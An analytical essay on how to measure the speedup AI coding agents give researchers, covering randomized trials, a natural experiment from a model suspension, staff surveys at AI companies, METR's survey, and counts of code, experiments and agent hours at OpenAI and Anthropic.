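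The design also leaves out early adopters, who may gain the most. Anthropic found that researchers who had already taken up coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, although they may have been more productive to begin with. The pool of people to recruit is also shrinking, as regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in the survey rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. An AI company that tried this with its own researchers would presumably find hardly any who don't use them.

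### Eight hours with an older or a newer model

People who refuse to work without AI may still agree to work with an AI that is a few months old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot based on this idea. Participants worked with one of two Anthropic models, chosen at random: Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Fable 5, released that June. Each had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.)

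Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

Because everyone does the same task, nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. The design also accounts for differences in quality, at least for work like this, where the speed of the script measures how good the work is. Researchers can compare how long each group takes to reach the same quality.

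But a ratio of times can make a small difference in results look large. Suppose the Opus group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in the first four hours, then took another four hours to reach 28. (These running times are invented.) If the Fable group reached 28 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speedup would be 1.8, but its script would be less than two minutes faster than the Opus group's at that point. The ratio can also understate the advantage, because it doesn't count improvements the Fable group makes in its remaining 3.6 hours.

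The task probably favours the stronger model. An agent can run the script, time it, change something and try again, with little need for a human to judge whether the change helped. Much of AI research lacks such quick, clear feedback, and the participants did not have to decide whether the script was worth speeding up. The 1.8 is a task speedup for one piece of research engineering, based only on active human time, so it may not equal the reduction in total time from start to finish.

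METR published the result as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its main research posts. The pilot was meant to try out a method, and it used only one task, so it can't show how much the speedup varies between tasks.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US government export control directive forced the company to suspend access for all customers. Access returned 19 days later, on July 1. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter might.

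Claude Code can add a line to a code change naming the model used. Hua used these lines in public pull requests to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 other developers who used Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available during the suspension, and whose pull requests never named Fable 5.

The main outcome was whether a project merged (accepted) a pull request within seven days. Hua fitted this equation:

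Y = α + γ + β₀·P₀ + β₁·P₁ + β₃·P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if the project merged the pull request in time and 0 if not. The term α is a separate constant for each developer, which removes lasting differences between people, and γ is a separate constant for each day, which removes changes that affected everyone. The P terms mark pull requests by the Fable 5 group before the release (P₀), during the first three days of access (P₁) and after access returned (P₃), so each β compares its period with the suspension. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃. This estimate is right only if the two groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

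The developers switched models. Among the Fable 5 group's pull requests that carried a Claude line, 82% named Fable 5 in the first three days. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and about three quarters named Opus 4.8. The group's merge rate barely changed. It was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

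Many of the developers stayed with other models after Fable 5 came back, when only 27% of these pull requests named it. Use of Fable 5 was 54 percentage points higher on average across the two periods of access than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives an estimate of 2.7 points for pull requests that actually involved Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

Hua ran many versions of the analysis, which gave estimates from −0.1 to 3.7 points. Only one estimate, a gain of 3.6 points, was statistically distinguishable from zero. That version included all of the developers' pull requests, whether or not they named a model, and weighted every developer equally so that a few very active people could not dominate the result. The typical developer may therefore have benefited slightly.

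However, the merge rate had little room to rise, because before the release projects already merged 92.7% of this group's pull requests within a week. In a sample Hua examined more closely, the developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% of them had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour. A merge here mostly means that developers were satisfied with their own changes, whereas those in METR's first trial usually had to satisfy a reviewer.

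A developer who works faster would merge more pull requests, not a larger share of them. The Fable 5 group opened 4.8 pull requests per person per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so losing the model didn't visibly slow them down. But this is a weak test, because only 2% of all their pull requests named Fable 5 after access returned, and for most of the others nobody can tell which agent, if any, the developer used. Hua also had no reliable comparison group for these counts, because of how the comparison developers entered the sample.

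A second part of the study provides a better test. It covers six ordinary model upgrades between February and September 2026. Hua compared developers who switched to a new Claude model at its release with those who didn't, in the week before and the week after. Those who switched gained 2.4% in merged pull requests per week relative to the others, with an interval from a 4.9% loss to a 10.2% gain. The developers chose whether to switch, so selection could still distort the result, though people keen on new tools would probably make the gain look bigger.

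Selection matters when a comparison of models doesn't follow the same people. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests that named Opus 4.8 than for those that named Fable 5, which would suggest that the weaker model did better. When the comparison was limited to the same developer working in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and could easily be chance. Most of the apparent advantage came from differences in who was using each model and what they were working on.

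### Why the pilot found a gain and the suspension did not

The pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, while the suspension compared it with the newer Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from real software projects, Anthropic reported scores of 53.4% for Opus 4.6, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 80.0% for Fable 5. The gap was 26.6 points in the pilot and 10.8 in the suspension. If each point multiplied speed by the same factor, a speedup of 1.8 over the larger gap would mean about 1.27 over the smaller one. This is only a rough guide, because benchmark points don't convert to speed at a fixed rate.

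A speedup of 1.27 on agents' tasks could easily fail to show in the number of merged pull requests. The upgrades for which Anthropic published both scores gained 11 points on average, about the same as the gap in the suspension. If developers spent all their time on tasks that became 1.27 times as fast, and used the time saved to do more of them, they would merge 27% more pull requests. The upper end of Hua's interval is 10.2%, which rules this out. But if such tasks take up only a third of a developer's time, her total output rises by about 8%, which is within the interval, so the two studies can both be right.

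The kind of task probably matters too. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Developers who switched did not write longer pull request descriptions, mention more files or add more new features, so they don't seem to have moved on to harder work in the first week. The pilot's task, by contrast, had no set end point, so a stronger model could keep finding ways to improve the script. Researchers at AI companies do both kinds of work, and neither study shows in what proportion.

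The people in the suspension study had also used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it. Three days, or even the one week after each upgrade, may be too short if getting the most from a new model means changing which tasks people hand over and how much they check. The pilot's participants had no more time to learn, but they also could not choose their tasks and had to use the model on work where it could help.

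For these reasons, the suspension is good evidence that Fable 5 didn't quickly transform the output of developers who already had Opus 4.8, but poor evidence that it saved them no time. Hua acknowledges that measuring the time saved would require a randomized trial.

### Multiplying the gains from one model to the next

New models come out every few months. If researchers measured each one against its predecessor, they could try to multiply the results and get a total uplift over no AI, without asking anyone to work by hand. For a single task, the arithmetic is exact:

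time without AI ÷ time with new model = (time without AI ÷ time with old model) × (time with old model ÷ time with new model)

The first factor on the right still requires a comparison with no AI. The natural estimates to use are the second trial's, 1.22 for returning developers and 1.04 for new ones. Multiplying them by the pilot's 1.8 gives 2.2 and 1.9. But the second trial mostly involved models from late 2025, so the product leaves out any change in speedup between those models and Opus 4.6. It also carries over all of the second trial's selection effects, and it combines a factor measured on bug fixes and features in open-source projects with one measured on the task of speeding up a fine-tuning script.

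Even with perfect measurements, multiplying a researcher's uplift by the speedup on one task doesn't give her new total uplift. The researcher in the earlier example, whose uplift is 1.6, codes for half of her 40-hour week and does it four times as fast with AI. If the next model makes her coding another 1.8 times faster, it takes 2.8 hours instead of five, and the week's work takes 22.8 hours. Her uplift is now 1.76, only 10% higher, whereas multiplying 1.6 by 1.8 would have given 2.9. Each further speedup of her coding adds even less.

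Measuring total output at each step, as Hua's count of merged pull requests partly does, would avoid this mistake, but small errors would then compound. Five upgrades took Anthropic's Opus models from version 4.5 to 5.5 between February and September 2026. If each had raised output by 2.4%, the total gain would be 13%. At the upper end of Hua's interval, 10.2% per upgrade, the total gain would be 63%, and at the lower end output would have fallen by 22%. So even when the estimate for a typical upgrade looks close to zero, the total change over eight months could be a large gain or a large loss.

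The tasks also change along the way. A developer with a strong model takes on jobs that nobody would have done by hand, like the two big tasks in the example above. A chain based on those jobs would give a very large uplift even if they are worth little, because they would take so long without AI, while a chain based on the jobs people did before AI would leave out the value of the new ones.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a method that doesn't need the chain. For each task, someone estimates how long a person would need without AI, then an engineer does it with the latest agent while researchers record the time. The example given is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), which would have taken a programmer an estimated 80 hours in 2022. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost roughly $10,000,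 or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research.

Estimating how long each task would have taken without AI would be cheap enough to repeat for every new model, and no one would have to work without AI. But any error in the estimated hours changes the measured uplift by the same proportion. If the estimate for an interpreter is 80 hours but it would really have taken 40, the true uplift on that task is half the reported one. Random errors partly cancel out over 50 tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate would still inflate the average. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts of their times without AI were only moderately accurate, even for short tasks in code they knew well.

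## Asking researchers how much faster they are

Surveys avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, because nobody has to give up AI. They are also cheap, and a company can survey its own researchers without disrupting their work. Much of the direct public evidence on uplift inside AI companies therefore consists of employees' own estimates. But employees have to compare what they did with what they imagine they would have done without AI, and the wording of the question affects what they imagine.

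### What "four times as productive" can mean

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff using its new model Mythos Preview estimated their productivity uplift at about 4. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, pointed out several things this could mean. An employee might mean that Anthropic would get as much done without AI if everyone worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. This is a researcher uplift of 4. She might mean that Anthropic would need four times as many people to get as much done without AI, which is a smaller effect. She might also mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, or that AI does three quarters of the work.

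Greenblatt thought a researcher uplift of 4 was very unlikely. If he came to believe it, his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. His own low-confidence guess for the uplift was 1.55, and he thought that well-informed Anthropic employees were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Asking researchers how long last week's work would have taken without AI is especially risky. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours of work. Everything she did that week would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 + 120), so by this measure she worked 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the website without AI. Her value uplift is 1 if the website is worth as much to her as four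 hours of her usual work, and 1.1 if it's worth twice that.

Researchers also use AI to write code they would never write by hand. Kwa (2026) lists examples from METR, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check, and calls them "Cadillac tasks", a term borrowed from Tom Cunningham. If AI makes such a task 25 times faster, an hour with AI replaces 25 hours by hand. A sensible person spends that hour only if the result is worth at least an hour of her ordinary work, so each of the 25 hours replaced is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. But people also do these tasks because working with AI is fun, in which case the value can be even lower.

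The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* reports that in August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work, and that 27% of that assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have done otherwise. If both figures refer to working time, those tasks took up about 16% of all their time. If AI made those tasks ten times as fast and nothing else any faster, an employee who counted all her work, including those tasks, would report a speedup of about 2.5.

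She could instead count only the tasks she would have done anyway, but that would leave out any valuable work AI has made possible. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees count all their current tasks and so overestimate their gains.

Respondents also have to decide which world without AI to imagine. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) mentions concern among the company's engineers that their skills are wasting away. An engineer who has hardly written code by hand for a year would be slower without AI today than if AI coding tools had never existed. The progress multiplier depends on the comparison with a company that never had these tools, but her most recent memory of working without AI may be of a service outage.

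### How Anthropic's figures rose from 1.5 to 12

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Uplift from Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity uplift from Opus 4.6 | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| March 2026 | About 130 staff, in a poll on Slack | Own output with Mythos Preview | about 4 |
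| Autumn 2026 | Staff, informally | Uplift from internal models | about 12 |

At face value, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 rose from 0.5 to 11 in about 15 months. It doubled every three and a half months, faster than the five-month doubling time Daniel Kokotajlo forecast. The models improved a lot over this period, but the people asked and the questions also changed, so the series doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

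The median reported speedup stayed at twofold between November and February, although Opus 4.6 was the better model. Anthropic had picked heavy users for its earlier surveys, and gave this as the reason the February results were more modest. A month later, the reported speedup had doubled to fourfold. Mythos Preview was a large step up, but the new figure came from a Slack poll, which mostly reaches people who feel like answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the poll as informal and biased towards heavy users. Anthropic later wrote that the fourfold figure was probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

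Researchers may also overestimate their speedup for a while after they get a better model. They first think of the tasks that used to take up their week and now take minutes, and only later notice that the tasks that haven't become faster now fill their time.

With so few respondents, the choice of average matters too. The 16 answers in February ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.52. If only one person answered 8, the mean of the other 15 was about 2.2. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it doesn't reflect real gains by a few exceptional users, which add to a company's output.

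Todd gives the March figure as a geometric mean and Kwa gives it as a median. A geometric mean is suitable when people's errors multiply or divide the true value. Suppose AI doubles the output of two people, but one reports a factor of 1 and the other a factor of 4. The ordinary mean of their answers is 2.5, while the geometric mean (the square root of 1 × 4) is 2. No average corrects the error if everyone errs in the same direction, as they might if they are enthusiastic about a product they helped build.

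Anthropic's leaders have given much lower numbers, partly because they were estimating a different quantity. In February 2026, when the median staff estimate was 2, the chief executive Dario Amodei said in a podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Under the conversions in the first section, a researcher uplift of 2 makes software progress about 1.46 times as fast and capabilities progress about 1.23 times as fast. If Amodei meant capabilities progress, the two estimates nearly agree. In late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies had estimated that AI made their whole companies only about 1.15 times as fast.

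The March figure is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote about it. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would require an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it observed. Greenblatt estimates that a researcher uplift of a little over 5 would be enough. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how research speeds up, or it doesn't think its staff's "4" means they do research four times as fast. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question it asked staff or how long they spent answering it. Anthropic released more details later, with Opus 4.7.

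The twelvefold figure that Cotra reports is the least formal of all, and it concerns internal models that outsiders can't try.

OpenAI has been more reluctant to turn its researchers' impressions into a number. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports only that many staff had a broad impression of agents "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The November follow-up treats researchers' perspectives as one measure of the research process, and covers changes in code and the number of experiments separately.

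### METR's attempt to separate speed from value

METR's own survey, published in May 2026, is much more detailed than the surveys at Anthropic. Between February and April, METR collected usable answers from 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI coding agents for only seven months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

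One question concerned speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others concerned value, which METR defined as whatever the respondents, their team or their leaders would find valuable. Respondents estimated:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them;
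- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median speedup was 3, but the median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. METR had expected speedup to be higher than value uplift, because people take on low-value tasks that AI makes quick to do, but it had expected an even larger gap. Perhaps people do less of this work than METR thought, or perhaps some respondents found value hard to think about and gave answers closer to their speedup.

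The answers to the three value questions were less consistent than they should have been. Someone who needs two months without AI to match one month with it should produce about half as much value per month without it, but the answers about months and about fractions differed noticeably. The number of copies should have been higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate, but METR found no clear sign of this. A forecaster using these answers would therefore get quite different results depending on which wording she picked. With Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 1.4 makes software progress 1.2 times as fast, and an uplift of 2 makes it almost 1.5 times as fast.

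In METR's survey, the median respondent put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

The sample is far from representative. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. About 70% of participants were paid, at an average of $200. People who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains, as did people at startups. If such people were more likely to answer a long survey about AI, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

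METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of all the groups METR compared. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their speed, and have adjusted their answers towards the truth. They may instead have adjusted too far, or their work may suit AI less well.

At the other extreme, METR examined seven people who had given at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims about their agents' abilities that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

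METR also tried to check the answers against what respondents would pay for AI tools. The median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large uplift. Employers receive most of the value of their employees' extra output, so what employees would pay for the tools doesn't measure that value. METR had Claude guess respondents' salaries from their employers and locations, and some respondents had offered more than their entire estimated salary.

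The most useful result for AI companies is that reported speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as reported value. If Anthropic's staff meant speed when they gave their figure of 4 in March 2026, and if the same ratio held for them, that figure would correspond to a value uplift of 1.9 to 2.7. Both conditions are uncertain. The ratio might differ at Anthropic because few of METR's respondents did the same work as its researchers.

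### Sixteen employees and a safety decision

Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys to judge whether its models are dangerous. Its February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model did too well on most of the company's tests for them to settle the matter, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed it could.

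Five of the 16 had not chosen the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raised several other objections. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, despite the very different levels of risk. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help to rule a higher danger level in or out. The table with the key question was labelled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see",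 which could have nudged them towards a no. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and those people might have felt pressure to back down in a direct conversation. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but found no sign of strong pressure.

METR also doubted that employees could answer the question accurately, because developers in its first trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work. The employees had to judge what a model they had barely used might achieve after three months of improvements. Even if they were right that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, AI might still speed up research dramatically while people chose the direction.

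METR expected Anthropic to correct the report to mention the missing answer, so METR prepared an updated review that dropped this objection and a minor one but kept the rest. It agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports of automated research after months of public use. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "<1% chance" option or letting people give any percentage.

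The next survey, about Mythos Preview, was barely larger, with 18 respondents. Four of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) considers such answers useful but hard to convert into a measure of acceleration.

Bias could make the same survey overstate uplift and understate how close a model is to automating research. An employee's enthusiasm for the product would raise her estimate of her own productivity, while framing the survey as a way to rule out danger would make her less willing to say the model could replace a colleague.

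### Correcting for the error found in 2025

One could try to correct today's answers using the error METR measured in its first trial. After that trial, developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. One way is to divide the reported speedup by 1.5, the factor by which those developers overestimated theirs. Another is to treat the error as a fixed share of the time a task takes without AI, and add 39% of that time to the time people think they need with AI.

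| Reported factor | Divided by 1.5 | With 39% of the original time added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (August 2025) | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 2 (February 2026) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 (March 2026) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 (autumn 2026) | 8 | 2.1 |

The methods roughly agree for small gains but not for large ones. Adding 39% of the original time caps the speedup at about 2.6, even if AI does all the work instantly, so that method can't be right for very large gains. Dividing by 1.5 imposes no cap, but the 2025 data don't show whether the error stays at a factor of 1.5 when AI helps much more.

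The error may also be different in 2026. Kwa attributes part of the 2025 error to inexperience with AI, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial made the opposite error and underestimated their speedup. METR's developers were judging time on tasks they had chosen in advance, but Anthropic's staff can fill their weeks with Cadillac tasks, which adds an error that METR's trial was designed to exclude.

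METR's respondents who looked back to March 2025 seem to have made the same mistake as the developers in the trial. Their median of 1.3 is close to what those developers believed at the time, when the measured factor was 0.84. The respondents were different people with different work, and they were estimating value, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But there is no sign in their answers that another year of experience had made people more sceptical about the early tools.

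Events in autumn 2026 offer a rough test of how much to discount researchers' estimates. Greenblatt guessed that researcher uplift was 1.55, which in his formula means overall AI progress goes about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In November, the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, which requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7 in Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic's models had improved since his guess in the spring, but the heavy discount still led to a forecast that was too low.

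The staff's estimate of 12 is too high by about a fifth or by a factor of more than three, depending on the model. Under one model, the required uplift is 3.7. Cotra calculates about 10, because she gives researchers' labour a slightly smaller role and assumes that uplift has to keep growing as the easy improvements run out.

The test isn't fully independent of what Anthropic's staff believe. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed employees and saw the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much the staff's impressions contributed to METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the current speed-up.

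### Asking a better question

METR's question is a good starting point: how many months would a researcher have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's? If she would have needed three, her researcher uplift is 3. A website that would have taken weeks by hand but that nobody needed doesn't raise her uplift. Greenblatt would ask about the whole company and specify that everyone loses AI, or has only the AI of 2020. Otherwise, a researcher might imagine that only she loses AI and can still rely on her colleagues' faster work.

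METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR recommends managers, or people who study productivity within the company, because they see the output of many employees and help decide whether AI is worth its cost. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't representative. Managers who have approved large AI budgets have a reason to believe in the gains, and forecasters' answers may reflect their existing views about AI timelines. A company could ask both groups, as long as it reported their answers separately. Greenblatt would prefer that an outside organisation ask the same survey questions at every AI company.

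METR also suggests giving people's answers real consequences. Participants would name the payment they would accept for a month without AI, and some of them would then lose access. This would give participants a reason to think hard about the price, and researchers could see what those who lost access produced that month. But at a company where AI multiplies output several times over, each such month would be very expensive.

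An easier check is to question the same people again. METR wants to do this with its respondents, whose median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. Comparing that forecast with what they report then would show whether their answers are consistent over time, but consistent answers could still be overestimates.

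## Counting code, experiments and agents' work

AI companies also have records that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Their systems log every code change, every experiment and every hour an agent runs, so a company can compare this month with any earlier one. But most of this activity matters only if it leads to better models.

### Inputs, activity and results

Inputs are what a company puts into research, such as people's time, agents' time and computing power. Activity is what people and agents do with them, such as writing code, running experiments and completing tasks. Results are what the company wants from the research, chiefly better models. Uplift is about results, but results are the slowest to appear. METR points out that a speed-up in capabilities becomes visible only once a company has built a model that shows it.

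OpenAI's November 2026 report lists lines of code changed and research experiments as outputs, next to an index of its models' capabilities. Code is the output of an hour of programming, but for measuring the pace of AI research, code and experiments are better treated as activity, because even a thousand experiments don't improve a model if they teach researchers nothing.

### Agents' hours and what they would cost

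In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company counts every eight hours that agents run as a workday, including the hours of agents started by other agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour day a person works. This is possible because many agents run at once. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's working time. By June, the heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI regularly used more than 60 agent-hours in a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher from the November report.

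An agent that follows a wrong idea for eight hours adds a full workday to the count of agents' work, while one that solves the problem in ten minutes adds almost nothing. A better model could therefore lower the count while raising uplift, so the figures don't show that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues, and then almost six.

OpenAI also values its researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers would pay. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October, these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson fitted a trend to the company's data to get the growth rate in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days,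 $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher, though OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the increase could come from more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. Between the two reports, median spending rose fourfold but average running time rose only 1.8-fold. A median and an average aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests each hour of agent time became more expensive. Spending would be better evidence of value if researchers paid for agents out of a limited budget, because they would then stop spending when another dollar's worth of agent time was no longer worth a dollar to them.

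### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The best-known count of activity comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It compares how much code the company's contributors merge per day with how much they merged in 2021–2024. Kwa gives the recent figures:

| Period | Merged code per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
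| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |

The count leaves out unmerged drafts. An active contributor is anyone who has written some of the merged code in the past twelve months, so a person who made one small change last autumn counts as much as a full-time engineer.

This definition can distort the trend. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 100 lines of code a day, and AI then allows 100 salespeople to merge 10 lines a day each. The company now produces 10% more code, but the average per contributor falls from 100 lines to 55. If occasional contributors stopped writing code, the average would rise even though nobody had become faster. Kwa considers both possibilities and doubts that the second explains the increase.

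A bigger question is how valuable the lines are. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and some of the extra code comes from Cadillac tasks. Kwa's central estimate is that the eightfold increase reflects a researcher uplift of only about 2.5.

Companies also publish the share of new code that AI writes, which Chan and colleagues put at 50% for Google. If AI writes 90% of the code, programmers are not necessarily ten times as productive, even though they write only a tenth of it themselves. A writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that the gain would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. For example, if a programmer still writes her usual 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of charts and test pages that she glances at once, AI writes 90% of her code but she gets little more done than before.

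An alternative to counting lines is to estimate how many hours of work each change would take. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this on about 7,500 public pull requests to OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models each made an estimate after reading the description of the change, the number of lines in each file and a sample of the code. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and divided the hours among the people and days involved. A wordy solution to a small problem should count for less by this method than by lines. But unneeded work, such as a chart nobody needed, still counts for all the hours it would have taken to write.

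### More code, but few more releases

Studies outside the AI companies show how much activity and results can differ. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled. The share later reversed did not rise, so the increase was not simply broken code.

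However, the firm had set a target, which developers could meet by splitting their pull requests or by making small, low-priority improvements they had been putting off. Neither would cause more reversals. The study is good evidence that a company can double this kind of activity without an obvious loss of quality, but it can't show that the developers' work became twice as valuable.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% (a factor of 2.8), but releases by only 30% (a factor of 1.3). Downloads did not rise to match coding activity either.

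Most of the increase in code written did not carry through to finished products. Some of the extra code may have had little value, and steps such as reviewing code and deciding what to build may have become the bottleneck. But releases are also an imperfect measure of results. A team that releases monthly can put twice as much into each version without releasing more often, in which case the 30% figure is too low. Downloads depend on demand for software, which doesn't grow just because programmers work faster.

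AI companies have a similar chain, from code to experiments to methods used in the next model. Their code may lose less value along the way, because researchers use much of it themselves and don't need to find customers for it. But unlike most software teams, researchers also need chips to test their code.

### Experiments and calls for help

OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over this period. If a company doubles its chips, its researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI. The count also gives a five-minute test the same weight as a week-long training run.

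Total chip use can stay steady while the work changes. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it limited research on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop because those models had been using far more chips. The total therefore changed little, even though researchers could no longer work freely on Astra.

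OpenAI also has records showing that its researchers ask colleagues for less technical help. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is more persuasive than a count of agents' hours, because the researchers presumably got their answers some other way. But it covers only one type of work, and OpenAI doesn't convert it into hours saved.

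OpenAI sorted the agents' text by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text, but it would be small by this measure even if agents were good at it, because deciding what to try next takes far fewer words than writing the code to try it.

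### Tasks that agents finish alone

Success rates better reflect what agents achieve, because an agent has to succeed at a task, not just run, to raise them. OpenAI uses an AI system to review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen since January. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

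The November report uses an updated method and gives success rates without any intervention, as EconoTimes reports:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

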